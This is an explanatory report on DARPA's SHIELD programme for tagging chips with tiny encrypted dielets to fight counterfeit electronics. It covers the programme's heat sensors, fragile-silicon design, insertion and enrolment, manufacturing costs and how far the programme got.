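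Draper says the sensor does not discharge in typical surroundings. According to Freifeld and Chaparala, this is because charge loss levels off below a certain energy threshold. Bousquet and colleagues give a possible reason for this. The heat of assembly uses up many of the ions in the oxide, leaving only the other discharge mechanism, which can be negligible at 100 or 120 °C. Their patent includes a graph of a sensor held just under 100 °C, with two brief rises to about 230 °C around 20 minutes apart. The voltage falls at each rise and stays flat in between. But even at the flash-memory rate, the sensor would lose only about a five-hundredth as much charge in 20 minutes at 100 °C as in one soldering, which is too little to see on a graph. Only a much longer test could show whether the reading stays stable over ten years in a hot machine.

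### Telling a removal from ordinary soldering

Heat indicates tampering only when it has no legitimate cause, and an untampered chip may reach its final owner with several thermal events on its dielet's sensor. Every surface-mounted chip goes through a soldering oven during board assembly. A board with components on both sides usually goes through twice, and a repair adds more heat. Packaging can also heat the dielet, as can burn-in, in which manufacturers run military chips at around 125 °C for days to weed out weak ones.

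Bousquet and colleagues deal with this by comparing each reading with the previous one instead of with a fixed limit. The manufacturer reads the sensor after packaging and records the result as a reference. Distributors repeat the reading, which should not change in storage. Soldering the part to a board lowers the charge, so a reading taken after assembly becomes the new reference. If a later check finds less charge, the part has been heated again, perhaps by someone removing it from the board to sell.

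If a recycler takes a chip from a scrapped computer and offers it as new, the sensor will show at least the original soldering, provided the last reference dates from before assembly. Repair shops can mix a special alloy into the solder that lets it melt far below 200 °C, so removing the chip might leave no trace, but the charge lost in the first soldering does not come back. If the original assembler recorded a new reference after soldering, such a removal could leave the reading unchanged. The server would then need a record that the part belongs on a board, so that a loose part with the same identity arouses suspicion.

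The sensor records heat and radiation, so it does not register use that involves neither. Many processors sit in sockets instead of being soldered, and can be removed without heat. If Draper is right about the sensor's stability, such a chip can run for years and go back into its box with the same sensor reading as a new one.

The method also depends on who may change the reference value. An assembler must be able to enter a lower value after soldering, or every chip on the finished board would fail its next check. A dishonest firm with the same permission could enter a new value for a used chip, which would then pass. Bousquet and colleagues suggest sending reference values to a "record authority" that stores them as authenticated. The authority can confirm which firm sent a value, but it can't tell whether the heating happened on a production line or in a recycler's workshop. It would need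 other evidence, such as an invoice or the part's location.

### Sandia's heat-sensitive film

RFID Journal reported in 2016 that Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre on Northrop Grumman's team, was developing a thin film whose electrical resistance changes at high temperature. Measuring the resistance might also show how many times the part had got that hot.

The magazine gave the threshold as at least 220 °C but converted it to 392 °F, which is 200 °C. The difference matters for tin-lead solder, which remains common in military electronics. It melts at 183 °C, and a technician can work with it at around 210 °C. A sensor with a threshold of 200 °C would register that heat, while one set to 220 °C could miss it. The difference doesn't matter for common lead-free solder, which melts at about 217 °C, because the ovens used to solder with it go well above either threshold.

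*Different Approaches for Enhancing the Thermal Stability of Ge2Sb2Te5 Thin Films* (Adams, Childs and colleagues, 2016), a conference abstract from Sandia, describes a material that would fit. It is a compound of germanium, antimony and tellurium, studied for use in computer memory and heat sensors. The atoms in a fresh film have no regular order. Above a certain temperature they form crystals, and in most of the films the resistivity then fell by a factor of about 100,000. The pure compound crystallises at around 150 °C. Adding about 7 percent carbon raised that temperature by roughly 115 degrees, so a smaller amount would give a threshold of 200 or 220 °C. This was probably the film in Northrop Grumman's plans, but the abstract does not mention SHIELD.

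A tiny circuit can detect a drop by a factor of 100,000 much more easily than a small shift in voltage. Reheating the film would not reverse the drop unless it melted the film, at around 600 °C. But the first legitimate soldering would trip a film that changes abruptly, and the film could then record little about a later removal. Adams and colleagues also made layered films with more than 9 percent carbon, which changed gradually over a broad range of temperatures. Such a film might register repeated heating. Otherwise, a dielet would need several films with different thresholds, or it would be useful mainly for showing that a part is still unused.

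It is also unclear how much of this sensor work ended up in finished dielets. RFID Journal describes a temperature sensor as part of Northrop Grumman's design. Kane and colleagues list the antennas, key and encryption engine of SRI's dielet but no tamper sensor. If SRI left one out, its dielet had to rely on fragility and the server's record to tie it to its host chip.

### A dielet that breaks when someone moves it

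A counterfeiter who can't copy a dielet's key may try to move a working dielet from a cheap or broken chip to a fake one. The fake would then answer every challenge correctly. To prevent this, Draper made the dielet strong enough for normal handling but too weak to survive removal.

Silicon is brittle, but its strength varies from die to die because grinding and sawing leave tiny cracks and scratches. Making dies thinner would weaken them without making their strength more predictable. Freifeld and Chaparala instead etched patterns of trenches into the back of the silicon, underneath the circuit, so that the design determines where the dielet breaks. In their example, a test wafer 10 micrometres thick has trenches 7 micrometres deep, leaving 3 micrometres of silicon at the thinnest points. A standard factory can make the circuit before the trenches are etched.

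They describe two ways for a dielet to fail. It may shatter, or the mechanical stress in the silicon may change enough to disrupt the circuit, since stress alters how well transistors conduct. Either would leave the counterfeiter with a useless tag. They used simulations to predict the stresses, then made and broke many versions to check the predictions. Some of the designs made the die stronger. They do not give a cause, but etching can strengthen a die by removing silicon that grinding has damaged. A thin die with grooves isn't necessarily fragile, so a manufacturer would have to test each pattern on real parts.

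Thickness also makes a large difference, because the bending load that breaks a flat piece of silicon is proportional to the square of its thickness. Thinning the silicon from 10 micrometres to 3 reduces that load to 9 percent of its original value, and the extra stress at the corners of a trench reduces it further. A 7-micrometre trench would leave SRI's 30-micrometre dielet with 59 percent of its strength and Northrop Grumman's 20-micrometre dielet with about 42 percent. Either company could have etched deeper, but the results from Draper's thin test wafer do not necessarily apply to thicker dielets.

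Draper's poster does not give the most useful figure for a buyer, the share of dielets that still work after a skilled person has tried to remove them. According to the poster, the dielet will destroy itself when someone uses "standard reverse-engineering de-processing techniques", which include dissolving the plastic and grinding the package down to the die. But a counterfeiter could saw out a small block of the package with the dielet still inside and glue it into another package. The plastic would still support the silicon, and a water-cooled saw would produce little heat. The seam might show under a microscope, but inspecting every part that way would remove much of the benefit of a quick check.

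It may be easier still to replace the chip and leave the dielet alone. In SRI's demonstration, the dielet sat in a small well in a Kyocera package. If a package like this has a removable lid over the host die, someone could open it, swap the die and reseal the lid. Resealing it with molten metal would heat the dielet's sensor, but gluing it need not. DARPA wanted the dielet to report exposure to light, which might reveal an open lid if the sensor were underneath it. Freifeld and Chaparala say only that the floating-gate technology "can be adapted" to detect light and chemicals, and their published tests cover heat and X-rays.

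### Who inserts and enrols the dielet

None of these protections helps if the dielet goes into the wrong package. SRI enrolled each dielet with the server before it had a host chip. Somebody has to add a second entry later to record which chip the dielet went into, along with the part number, quality grade, date and sensor reading. The cryptography protects the first entry well, but the accuracy of the second depends on the person or machine that inserted the dielet.

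Bernstein and colleagues write that SRI expected chipmakers to send finished, packaged chips to a SHIELD facility, which would install the dielets and then return the chips or forward them to a distributor or equipment maker. The facility could place the dielet in a recess in a custom package or attach it to the surface of an ordinary package with epoxy. The chipmaker would not need new equipment.

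Under this arrangement, the facility vouches for chips it did not make. If someone swaps a tray of genuine chips for fakes on the way to the facility, it will give every fake a valid dielet, and the server will confirm each one from then on. Older stock carries the same risk. DARPA proposed attaching dielets to "existing trusted components", but someone would first have to authenticate those components by the slow methods that SHIELD was meant to replace.

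If the dielet were inserted during packaging, nobody could swap the chip in transit between the two steps. But chips that then failed their final test would already have working dielets. A separate facility could receive only the chips that passed, and could refuse to tag more chips than the brand owner had ordered. A company could prevent these swaps and still control which chips get working dielets by installing the dielet at packaging and activating it on the server only after the final test, provided that the packaging plant cannot activate dielets itself.

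The same slides propose recording each step on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. Their example is a Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before installation. Reading the dielet at each handover would narrow down where a problem arose, and the shared ledger would stop one company from quietly rewriting its entries afterwards. It would not correct an entry that was false from the start. If the facility received a counterfeit memory chip and recorded it as genuine under dielet 4,711, the ledger would preserve that error.

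### The check against each kind of counterfeit

The table shows how the whole scheme would handle the six kinds of counterfeit that DARPA listed, assuming that the buyer expects a dielet, the sensor works as Draper reports and the keys are still secret.

| Kind of counterfeit | What the reader would show | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled part sold as new | A valid answer, with a sensor reading below the reference or a record that the part is on a board | Someone inserted the dielet before first use and recorded an honest reference; earlier use involved soldering, or the record mentions it |
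| Unlicensed overproduction | No answer if the factory has no spare dielets; otherwise a normal pass | The brand owner controls the supply and activation of dielets |
| Test reject or sub-standard part | A normal pass, unless the record lists the failure | Insertion or activation follows the final test, or someone enters the failure |
| Falsely marked part | A valid answer and a record of the true grade and date | The record is correct, and the operator compares it with the markings |
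| Clone or copy | No answer or a wrong one; a normal pass if it has a genuine dielet | Nobody moved a working dielet into the clone, and nobody enrolled one for it |
| Covertly repackaged part | No answer from the new package, or a sign of damage or heat if someone moved the dielet too | The dielet does not survive the move, and the insertion facility refuses the part |

The scheme is strongest against false marking. The server's record takes precedence over whatever a counterfeiter has printed on the package, and sanding off the old markings may well destroy a dielet just beneath the surface. The scheme also works well against recycled parts, because most of them have been through an oven and the dielet keeps a lasting record of the heat. The workshops that the Senate committee described in 2011 dealt mainly in recycled parts, so a reliable heat record alone would have been valuable.

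The sensors and the dielet's fragility do almost nothing to catch overproduced chips or test rejects, because no one has tampered with these parts. Catching them depends on stock control and the server's record. Likewise, a genuine chip in the wrong hands, such as an illegally exported AI accelerator, would pass unless the record listed who was supposed to have it.

A factory that has no access to dielets can make a perfect electrical copy and still fail the check. But a clone maker with a corrupt contact at the insertion facility can get a valid dielet for every part, and the buyer's reader will show the same result as for the original. Distinguishing these two clones takes an honest record, because the dielet doesn't sense or compute anything that separates them. The guarantee of host chip authenticity that Bernstein and colleagues claim for SHIELD therefore depends on that record.

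A missing answer is suspicious only if the buyer has reason to expect a dielet in the part. For many years, most chips on the market would have been made without one, including the discontinued parts that military buyers look for on the open market. A counterfeiter could destroy the dielet in a recycled chip, print an earlier date on the package and sell it as a part from before SHIELD. To stop this, a manufacturer could publish the date from which all its parts contain dielets. But a buyer who needs a part from before that date would still have to inspect it with solvents and microscopes.

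### How far this supports "100 percent assurance"

DARPA's promise is not true of the dielet alone. It comes closer to being true when the dielet is combined with honest insertion, complete records, secret keys and a buyer who knows what to expect, but much of the assurance then comes from people and databases. The promise also depends on the dielet never surviving a transfer, and Draper has published a design and a method for this but no success rate.

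Even a check that caught every counterfeit would not necessarily be reliable, because some genuine parts would also fail it. Suppose that a buyer tests 10,000 chips, of which 100 are counterfeit, and the check catches them all. If one percent of the genuine parts also fail, because of a broken dielet or an unrecorded repair, the buyer will reject another 99 chips, and about half the rejected parts will be genuine. A failed check would therefore be a reason to look closer, not proof of fraud, but the buyer would have only 199 chips to inspect in a laboratory instead of 10,000.

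RFID Journal reported that Northrop Grumman's team planned to mix counterfeits with real parts in realistic tests during the last phase. Those tests could have measured how often the system accepted counterfeits and how often it rejected genuine parts. The published results from Draper and SRI cover individual components and successful authentications, not the detection of fakes among genuine chips.

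*Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, DARPA's web page for the programme, gives a more modest goal of making counterfeiting too complex and time-consuming to be profitable. This goal is easier to defend because the binding doesn't have to be unbreakable. If one attempt to transplant a dielet costs *a* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, each working transplant costs *a/p* on average, and the fraud is profitable only if the fake brings in more than that. If an attempt costs 20 dollars and 5 percent succeed, a working transplant costs 400 dollars, so a counterfeiter would lose money on a five-dollar transistor. SRI demonstrated its dielet in the package of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure after purchase. The most expensive chips of that type sell for thousands of dollars, so a counterfeiter would still make a large profit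 on them with the same dielet.

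## Making, testing and inserting dielets, and what they cost

A chipmaker will tag a part only if the protection is worth more than the cost of the dielet and of fitting it. DARPA's target of one cent per dielet was low enough for "even low-cost devices", according to RFID Journal. But that target doesn't cover testing the dielet, giving it a key, thinning it, cutting it out of its wafer, picking it up and fixing it in a package. The dielet's small size lowers the cost of the silicon but makes almost all of these steps harder.

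### Fitting millions of dielets on a wafer

A chip factory leaves narrow gaps, called streets, between the dies on a wafer, and a saw cuts along them. In *Method For Realizing Ultra-thin Sensors And Electronics With Enhanced Fragility*, a patent application from Draper, Cook, Duwel and colleagues (2018) state that conventional sawing needs streets at least 100 micrometres wide. Streets that wide take up about 2 percent of a wafer of chips 10 millimetres across, but 75 percent of a wafer of dielets. The table shows how many dielets would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, ignoring the unusable rim.

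| Street width | Dielets per wafer | Share of the wafer that becomes dielets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 micrometres | 1.8 million | 25% |
| 50 micrometres | 3.1 million | 44% |
| 20 micrometres | 4.9 million | 69% |
| 10 micrometres | 5.8 million | 83% |

Northrop Grumman's team used 20-micrometre streets and expected about four million dielets per wafer, according to a trade column on the company's conference talk (Garrou 2017, *IFTLE 363 IMAPS 2017 Part 4*). Dielet centres are then 120 micrometres apart, which gives 4.9 million positions. The rim, alignment marks and test structures would account for some of the difference, and the company may have allowed for faulty dielets. RFID Journal had reported 3.5 million a year earlier, which would fit streets of about 40 micrometres.

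### Testing dielets and writing their keys

In the wafer test, a factory presses fine needles onto metal pads on each die. A pad is typically around 50 micrometres wide, so four of them would cover a dielet completely. Time is a bigger problem, because testing the four million dielets on a wafer would take 46 days at one second each. If the machine and its operator cost 100 dollars an hour, the test would cost about 111,000 dollars per wafer, or almost three cents per dielet.

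The remedy is to reach many dielets each time the needles touch the wafer. The patent *Apparatus, system, and method for an integrated circuit* describes small control circuits in the margins between dies. The circuits form a chain that ends at a row of test pads, so needles on those pads can reach every die in the group. A shared circuit can also write the permanent memories of several dies at once. It is unclear whether either SHIELD team used this design, but both needed something like it. With 400 dielets in a group, four million would take 10,000 contacts. At ten seconds per contact, the tester would finish the wafer in 28 hours, for about 0.07 cents per dielet.

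Cutting the wafer destroys any test circuits in the streets between dielets, and after that a dielet can be reached only by radio. This helps security, since nobody can later use the test circuits to read or change a key. But if a dielet develops a fault during cutting or handling, only a radio check will find it. A full exchange takes about 23 milliseconds at Northrop Grumman's data rates, so checking four million dielets one after another would take about 26 hours, plus the time to move each one into position.

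SRI writes the key during the wafer test, so the dielet already holds its secret when it goes through the steps most likely to break or lose it. A dielet of Northrop Grumman's dimensions weighs about half a microgram, and a factory can hardly keep an exact count of four million. If a hundred go missing, managers will not know whether a saw destroyed them or an employee took them. This is another reason for the server to treat each identity as inactive until someone reports that the dielet is in a package.

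### Thinning and cutting

A standard 300-millimetre wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, so a full-thickness dielet would be almost eight times taller than it is wide. The working circuits lie within about a tenth of a micrometre of the surface, according to Cook and colleagues, and most of the silicon below only provides support. To reach SRI's 30 micrometres or Northrop Grumman's 20, the factory has to remove more than 95 percent of the wafer's thickness.

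The usual method is to grind the whole wafer thin, stick it to dicing tape and then saw it into dies. Slides from a 2010 talk to the IEEE CPMT Society, an engineering society for chip packaging, label this method "low yield" for thin dies and list warping among the problems.

Northrop Grumman reversed the order by cutting the wafer before thinning it. *Encapsulation Process for Semiconductor Devices* (Chorosinski, Ralston and Sundaram, 2020), a patent on work the company did under a government contract, describes the process. The factory makes shallow cuts in the front of the wafer while it is still thick, sticks the front to dicing tape, and grinds the back until the grinding reaches the cuts. The wafer then separates into dielets that stay on the tape, so nobody has to handle a large, thin sheet of silicon.

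However, grinding can damage the crystal to a depth of tens of micrometres, which may be the full thickness of a dielet. Cook and colleagues reproduce strength tests that other researchers published in 2006. Of the chips made by the conventional process, the weakest 1 percent had strengths of 100 megapascals or less, the weakest 10 percent about 150 or less, and the strongest 10 percent more than about 300. This wide spread is particularly bad for SHIELD because the weakest dielets would break in the factory and the strongest might survive a counterfeiter's attempt to move them.

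Draper proposed separating the dielets without the saw and the tape. The factory etches a trench around each dielet but leaves thin bridges of silicon, called tethers, that attach it to a surrounding frame. It then bonds the front of the wafer to a second wafer, which supports the frame but has a hollow opposite each dielet so that it doesn't touch the circuits. In the version that Cook and colleagues favour, the factory polishes or grinds away most of the silicon from the back, then removes the last 50 micrometres with acid while the wafer spins at a few thousand revolutions per minute. Once the acid reaches the trenches, only the tethers hold each dielet to the frame. Metal tracks on the frame can carry test signals and keys to the dielets before a vacuum tool punches the dielets out one by one.

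Etched trenches can be much narrower than saw cuts. Cook and colleagues give spacings of 10 micrometres or less and five million or more dielets per wafer. They expect the acid to leave stronger dies than grinding does, and they call the process "high-yield" but don't give a yield figure. But the method adds a second wafer, a bonding step and a bath of hydrofluoric and nitric acid to the manufacture of a dielet that has to sell for a cent.

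### Making a dielet large enough to handle

Placement machines pick up a component with a vacuum nozzle and release it over its target. A dielet may cling to the nozzle instead of dropping, because it is so small that the forces making it stick to surfaces (stiction) can equal or exceed its weight. Garrou reports that Northrop Grumman's team found picking and placing dielets "challenging". Georgia Tech's Packaging Research Center, a member of that team, had the job of developing a way to cut and handle them.

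The solution in the patent is to enclose each dielet in a larger block of plastic:

1. With the dielets still on the dicing tape, the factory shines ultraviolet light on them. The light softens the tape in the gaps, while the tape under each dielet stays in shadow and keeps its grip. A piston then pushes up from below and stretches the tape, which moves the dielets apart.
2. An oxygen plasma removes the glue from the exposed tape. The factory presses the dielets into a layer of epoxy or similar plastic, which covers their backs and sides. It does this in a vacuum, because trapped air could later make the layers separate.
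3. Ultraviolet light from the other side loosens the tape so that the factory can peel it off. A second layer of plastic covers the fronts, and the sheet cures in an oven at about 160 °C for an hour.
4. A saw or laser cuts the sheet into blocks 200 micrometres square. In the patent's example, a 20-micrometre dielet ends up in a block 40 micrometres thick.

Ordinary bulk feeders can load these blocks onto reels for a placement machine, and the factory can test them before or after loading and discard any that fail. The extra 10 micrometres of plastic above the dielet take up only about 2 percent of the half-millimetre reading distance.

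Only the tape in the gaps stretches, so to make room for a 200-micrometre block and a 20-micrometre saw cut, each gap has to grow from 20 micrometres to 120, six times its original width. The tape that Chorosinski and colleagues specify can stretch to only five times its length, but they also suggest stretching in several rounds and changing the tape partway, which would get around the limit. At the final spacing, four million dielets would cover a disc half a metre across, so a factory with equipment for 300-millimetre wafers would have to process each wafer in pieces. The patent's example is a piece of silicon 1.6 by 1.2 millimetres that yields 192 dielets. Its inventors write that the method can work on whole wafers, but they report no such run.

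They also state, without giving a measurement, that the block's weight exceeds the stiction. The block weighs four to five times as much as the bare dielet, but its top and bottom faces each have four times the area. If stiction grows with the area of contact, the extra weight and the extra stiction almost cancel. Any real improvement would then have to come from a less sticky surface or from the nozzle having more to grip.

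The plastic protects the dielet from rough handling by a placement machine, but it could also protect it when a counterfeiter cuts it out of a package, which may weaken SHIELD's defence against transplants. The heat of curing also limits the choice of sensor. The pure form of the germanium compound that Sandia studied crystallises at around 150 °C, so an hour at 160 °C would probably trip the sensor. A dielet using this compound would need the version with added carbon.

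Engineers are still looking for better ways to enclose such small dies. In an abstract for a semiconductor industry symposium, Victor (2025) described a test structure with chiplets 150 micrometres square and 10 to 30 micrometres thick, sealed in silicon dioxide. Silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of glass, helps keep the chiplets in position and can go back through ordinary chipmaking equipment. But the chiplets were passive test pieces, so the work does not show that finished radio tags would survive the process.

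### Ceramic packages, plastic packages and old stock

SRI's demonstration used a 228-lead ceramic package containing a Xilinx chip. The package came from Kyocera, a Japanese company on SRI's team. Ceramic suits a dielet in a well because manufacturers build such packages from layers of soft ceramic sheet and can leave a hole in the top layer before firing. The well keeps the dielet near the surface and in a known position, and inserting it does not require touching the host die or its wiring.

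SRI published a picture of the finished package, but the picture of a dielet going into the well is computer-generated, according to its caption on a poster by Kane and colleagues. They do not say whether a machine or a technician placed the dielet, how long the placement took, or how many attempts failed.

Most chips come in moulded plastic instead, which has no ready-made well for the dielet. The assembly plant attaches the die to a metal lead frame, connects it with fine wires and forces hot liquid resin around the assembly. Chorosinski and colleagues would put the plastic-covered dielet on the lead frame before moulding, which lets the plant use its existing placement machines and buries the dielet where a thief can't easily reach it.

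But a dielet on the lead frame may be too deep to read. In a package one millimetre thick, the frame is roughly half a millimetre below the surface, at the limit of the reader's range. In an older package three or four millimetres thick, it is far out of range. The metal under the dielet would also weaken the signal, because the reader's field drives currents in the metal that oppose the field. A plant could put the dielet on a raised support or over a gap in the frame, but each type of package would need its own design and test. Garrou writes that the team developed a technique for inserting dielets into host packages, but he does not give a reading range or success rate.

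A chip already in stock has a finished package, so someone has to glue the dielet to the outside. There it is easy to read and doesn't disturb anything inside the package, but it is exposed to cleaning fluids and rough handling, and a thief can get at the glue. A laser of the kind that engraves part numbers might cut a shallow pocket to protect the dielet, though the chip's owner would then have to show that the pocket did not let moisture in.

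Automation is also poorly suited to old stock, because the discontinued parts that military buyers need often come in small lots and many different packages, and an operator would have to set up the placement machine again for each one. For new chips, Bernstein and colleagues mention building the dielet's circuit into unused space on the host die, which avoids placement entirely. The chipmaker would then have to change its design, which DARPA had wanted to avoid.

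### What one cent per dielet has to cover

Four million dielets at one cent each bring in $40,000. That sum has to pay for the wafer, testing, keys, thinning, cutting and covering, as well as the supplier's overheads and profit.

Foundries negotiate wafer prices privately, and neither team has published what it paid. In large orders, a finished wafer on a 14-nanometre process probably cost several thousand dollars. At 4,000 to 10,000 dollars per wafer, the silicon in each dielet would cost 0.1 to 0.25 cents. SRI's 28-nanometre process was older and probably cheaper per wafer. The silicon cost would therefore be well below the target, leaving at least 30,000 dollars per wafer for the rest of the work.

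Losses would reduce that margin. If six steps after the wafer test each lost 5 percent of the dielets, only 74 percent would reach a customer, and the wafer would bring in about 29,400 dollars instead of 40,000. With the more expensive wafer, the supplier would then have less than 20,000 dollars left for everything else. That might be enough in a highly automated factory, but not if each dielet needed individual attention.

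A supplier also has to recover its fixed costs. The masks that carry a chip's pattern cost millions of dollars for a process this advanced. If a set cost five million dollars, the supplier would have to sell 500 million dielets at a cent each to take in that much, before paying for any wafers. Yet even a billion dielets a year would take only 250 wafers. A supplier that ordered so few could not expect a foundry's best prices, and might struggle to keep specialised thinning and handling equipment busy.

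### The cost of a protected chip

A chipmaker's first cost is placing the dielets. If a placement machine and its operator cost 100 dollars an hour and place 10,000 dielets in that time, each placement costs one cent, as much as the dielet itself. If a delicate procedure cuts the rate to 1,000 an hour, each placement costs ten cents.

Damage to the host chip can be more expensive still. If insertion ruins one chip in 10,000, it adds an average of 0.05 cents to the cost of a five-dollar chip and 50 cents to that of a 5,000-dollar chip. DARPA required that insertion leave the host's reliability unchanged, but a manufacturer would still have to prove this to its customers. For military and automotive parts, a change to the package usually means requalification, with new heat, moisture and vibration tests, and the manufacturer has to spread the cost of these tests over the chips it sells.

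SRI's plan to insert dielets at a separate SHIELD facility adds transport and would delay each shipment. Many customers could share the facility's machines, so a small chipmaker would not have to buy its own. But the facility's staff would have to unpack the chips, insert and check the dielets, and pack everything again. Many plastic packages absorb moisture from the air, so the staff would also have to keep these dry or bake them before resealing the bags.

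The table compares the cost of protecting 100 million copies of a 50-dollar chip with the cost of protecting 100,000. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, because neither SRI's slides nor Northrop Grumman's patent gives a cost for insertion or requalification.

| Item | Assumption | Per chip, 100 million chips | Per chip, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dielet | One cent each | 1 cent | 1 cent |
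| Placement | 100 dollars an hour, 10,000 placed per hour | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Ruined host chips | One in 10,000 | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Requalification | 200,000 dollars, once | 0.2 cents | 2 dollars |
| Separate facility | 200 dollars extra per 10,000 chips | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Readers | 500 at 200 dollars each | 0.1 cents | 1 dollar |
| Total | | 4.8 cents | About 3.05 dollars |

The dielet is about a fifth of the total cost in the large run, but halving its price in the small run would save only half a cent out of three dollars. Small runs are common in military electronics, which SHIELD was intended to protect, although manufacturers could reduce the cost per chip by sharing readers and qualifying one package for many parts.

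The server would add to the cost. If it cost a million dollars a year for 20 years, the operator would need two billion protected chips to bring the server's cost down to one cent per chip. Bernstein and colleagues' market analysis lists readers, maintenance, data management and help with prosecuting counterfeiters among the things a supplier could sell. The supplier could give the dielets away and charge for the service.

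### The claim of "less than one penny"

In 2019, Serge Leef of DARPA told AFCEA that the SHIELD dielet "costs less than one penny", while existing security devices started at 25 cents apiece. His figure is believable for the dielet alone. Silicon at 0.1 to 0.25 cents leaves room for testing and handling, provided that the factory runs at full scale and loses few dielets.

The comparison with 25 cents is less clear. Leef did not name the existing devices, but he also spoke of authentication devices on circuit boards, which he called cumbersome to design in. If he meant those, 25 cents was probably the price of a finished component, including packaging and the seller's profit, while the penny may have been only the cost of making a dielet. Both would still need placement, readers or other equipment, and a database. If those extras cost, say, ten cents per chip for both, the totals would be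 11 cents for SHIELD and 35 cents for the existing device. SHIELD would still save 24 cents per chip, but the existing device would cost about three times as much as SHIELD rather than 25 times.

Leef's figure of one cent per dielet also matches DARPA's 2014 requirement, and AFCEA's article gives no cost breakdown or production volume to show that anyone had achieved it. DARPA was still looking for companies to adopt the technology, so the figure was probably a projection for mass production, not a price a customer had paid. At one cent each, the 1,000 dielets in Northrop Grumman's contract would have been worth ten dollars, and at four million dielets per wafer, they would have taken up one four-thousandth of a wafer.

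## How far the programme got

Success in a programme like SHIELD can mean four things. The first is a working circuit, a dielet that answers a challenge correctly on a laboratory bench. The second is a working system, in which the dielet, host chip, reader and server complete a check together. The third is readiness for transfer, when a company has enough evidence from tests under realistic conditions to plan production. The fourth is routine use, when buyers check the parts they receive and act on the results.

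SRI showed a working circuit and a working system in 2018. DARPA claimed in 2019 that SHIELD was ready for transfer, but gave few details of the tests behind the claim and named no company that had adopted SHIELD.

### From dummy dielets to a tagged chip

DARPA spent the programme's first year writing specifications. In its February 2015 budget request, DARPA reported that it had set limits on the dielet's power use and on how long a check could take, defined the dielet's physical dimensions, planned how it would communicate with the server, and chosen an encryption standard. Prototype hardware was to follow in the 2016 budget year.

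The first objects researchers showed publicly, in September 2015, were dummies for practising cutting, sorting and placing such small pieces of silicon. Circuits Assembly's *DARPA Reveals Program for Anti-Counterfeiting Chips* described them as dielets "said to be capable of securing the authenticity" of electronics, which the dummies could not do. DARPA more carefully described what the dielet would do "if fully developed".

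Northrop Grumman moved into the second phase on schedule. DARPA announced a further $7.3 million for the company on 8 July 2016, a week before the first phase was due to end, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Northrop Grumman zeroes-in on technologies to protect military from counterfeit electronics* (2016). This suggests that DARPA was satisfied with the company's progress, but the article gives no test results. It says the three contractors "developed" dielets that can go inside a package without changing the host chip's design. The magazine published almost the same sentence in 2015 with "will develop", so the 2016 version may only restate the plan in the past tense.

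SRI gave the clearest demonstration. At a DARPA summit in July 2018, Bernstein and colleagues presented the tagged Xilinx chip described earlier, along with the reader, the phone and the server. An undated poster by Kane and colleagues shows the phone's screen beside the signal the reader picked up during a successful check. So at least one dielet worked inside a real package, together with the reader, phone and server needed to authenticate it.

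The demonstration does not show that Xilinx had adopted the dielet. The poster lists authors from SRI, the package maker Kyocera, and three smaller companies (Incyte, Tozny and Tyfone), but none from Xilinx.

The table compares these events with Northrop Grumman's timetable, as RFID Journal reported it in 2016. SRI may have had different deadlines.

| Deadline | Plan | Public record |
|---|---|---|
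| Mid-July 2016 | Chips and a reader for the dielet's key functions | DARPA extended Northrop Grumman's contract that month |
| January 2018 | A fully functional dielet, an end-to-end check and 1,000 dielets for insertion | SRI presented an end-to-end check in July 2018; it is unclear whether Northrop Grumman delivered its 1,000 dielets |
| January 2019 | Dielets in products, manufacturers on the network, trials with planted counterfeits | DARPA was testing two prototype dielets |
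| Some time in 2019 | Possible start of production and full-scale deployment | DARPA was looking for companies to take the technology over |

The entry for January 2019 comes from Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?*, which does not say who made the two prototypes. They were probably SRI's and Northrop Grumman's, since AFCEA names only those two industry teams. Draper's published work covers sensors, fragile silicon and manufacturing methods, so Draper may never have built a complete dielet.

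On this evidence, SHIELD was running somewhat late by the start of 2019. It was meant to be finishing trials at manufacturers but was still testing prototypes, and Serge Leef, who had replaced Bernstein as programme manager, still described one cent per dielet as a target. A delay of months would not be surprising for such an unusual chip. More importantly, the record doesn't cover the trials with planted counterfeits, which would have shown how well SHIELD worked.

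### What DARPA spent

The same budget request gives SHIELD's funding for three years. It appears under a slightly different name, Supply Chain Hardware Intercepts for Electronics Defense.

| Budget year | SHIELD funding |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $5.00 million |
| 2015 | $17.25 million |
| 2016 (requested) | $27.00 million |
| Total | $49.25 million |

This total is only $750,000 less than the $50 million that Scientific American reported for the whole four-year programme, but the 2016 budget year ended that September, with more than two years of work still to come. The Pentagon has two years to commit research funds, so some of the 2016 money could have paid for later work. Even so, the remaining $750,000 would hardly have covered a final phase with trials at several manufacturers. Either DARPA received less than it asked for in 2016 or the programme cost more than $50 million.

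Published contract values cover only part of the funding. The first three contracts and Northrop Grumman's extension total $30.5 million, including $19.6 million for Northrop Grumman. SRI's total is unknown. It credited a contract with a 2015 number in its 2018 slides, so DARPA probably extended that contract beyond the original $6.8 million.

### What technology readiness level 6 means

In 2019, AFCEA reported that DARPA and the contractors had demonstrated SHIELD's "proof of concept" and reached technology readiness level (TRL) 6. The Pentagon and other agencies rate a technology's maturity on this scale, which runs from 1 to 9. The table shows what five of the levels usually mean and what each might require of SHIELD.

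| Level | Usual meaning | What SHIELD might need |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Experiments prove the concept | A test circuit that receives power and answers by radio |
| 6 | A prototype system works in a relevant environment | Dielets, readers and a server that check packaged chips in conditions like those of a warehouse or factory |
| 7 | A prototype works in its operational environment | Staff at a real distributor or manufacturer check real shipments |
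| 8 | The final system passes its qualification tests | Mass-produced dielets in qualified packages |
| 9 | The system has proved itself in actual use | Buyers catch counterfeits with it |

AFCEA's wording is confusing, because "proof of concept" usually refers to level 3. Level 6 is more plausible, since SRI's demonstration included a finished package and a server on a commercial cloud.

The claim is harder to check. A relevant environment reproduces the important conditions of real use, and the people running a programme have some freedom to decide which conditions are important. For SHIELD, these might include untrained operators, scratched packages, poor internet connections and parts stored for years. AFCEA's article does not report where the tests took place, how many chips they covered or who assigned the rating.

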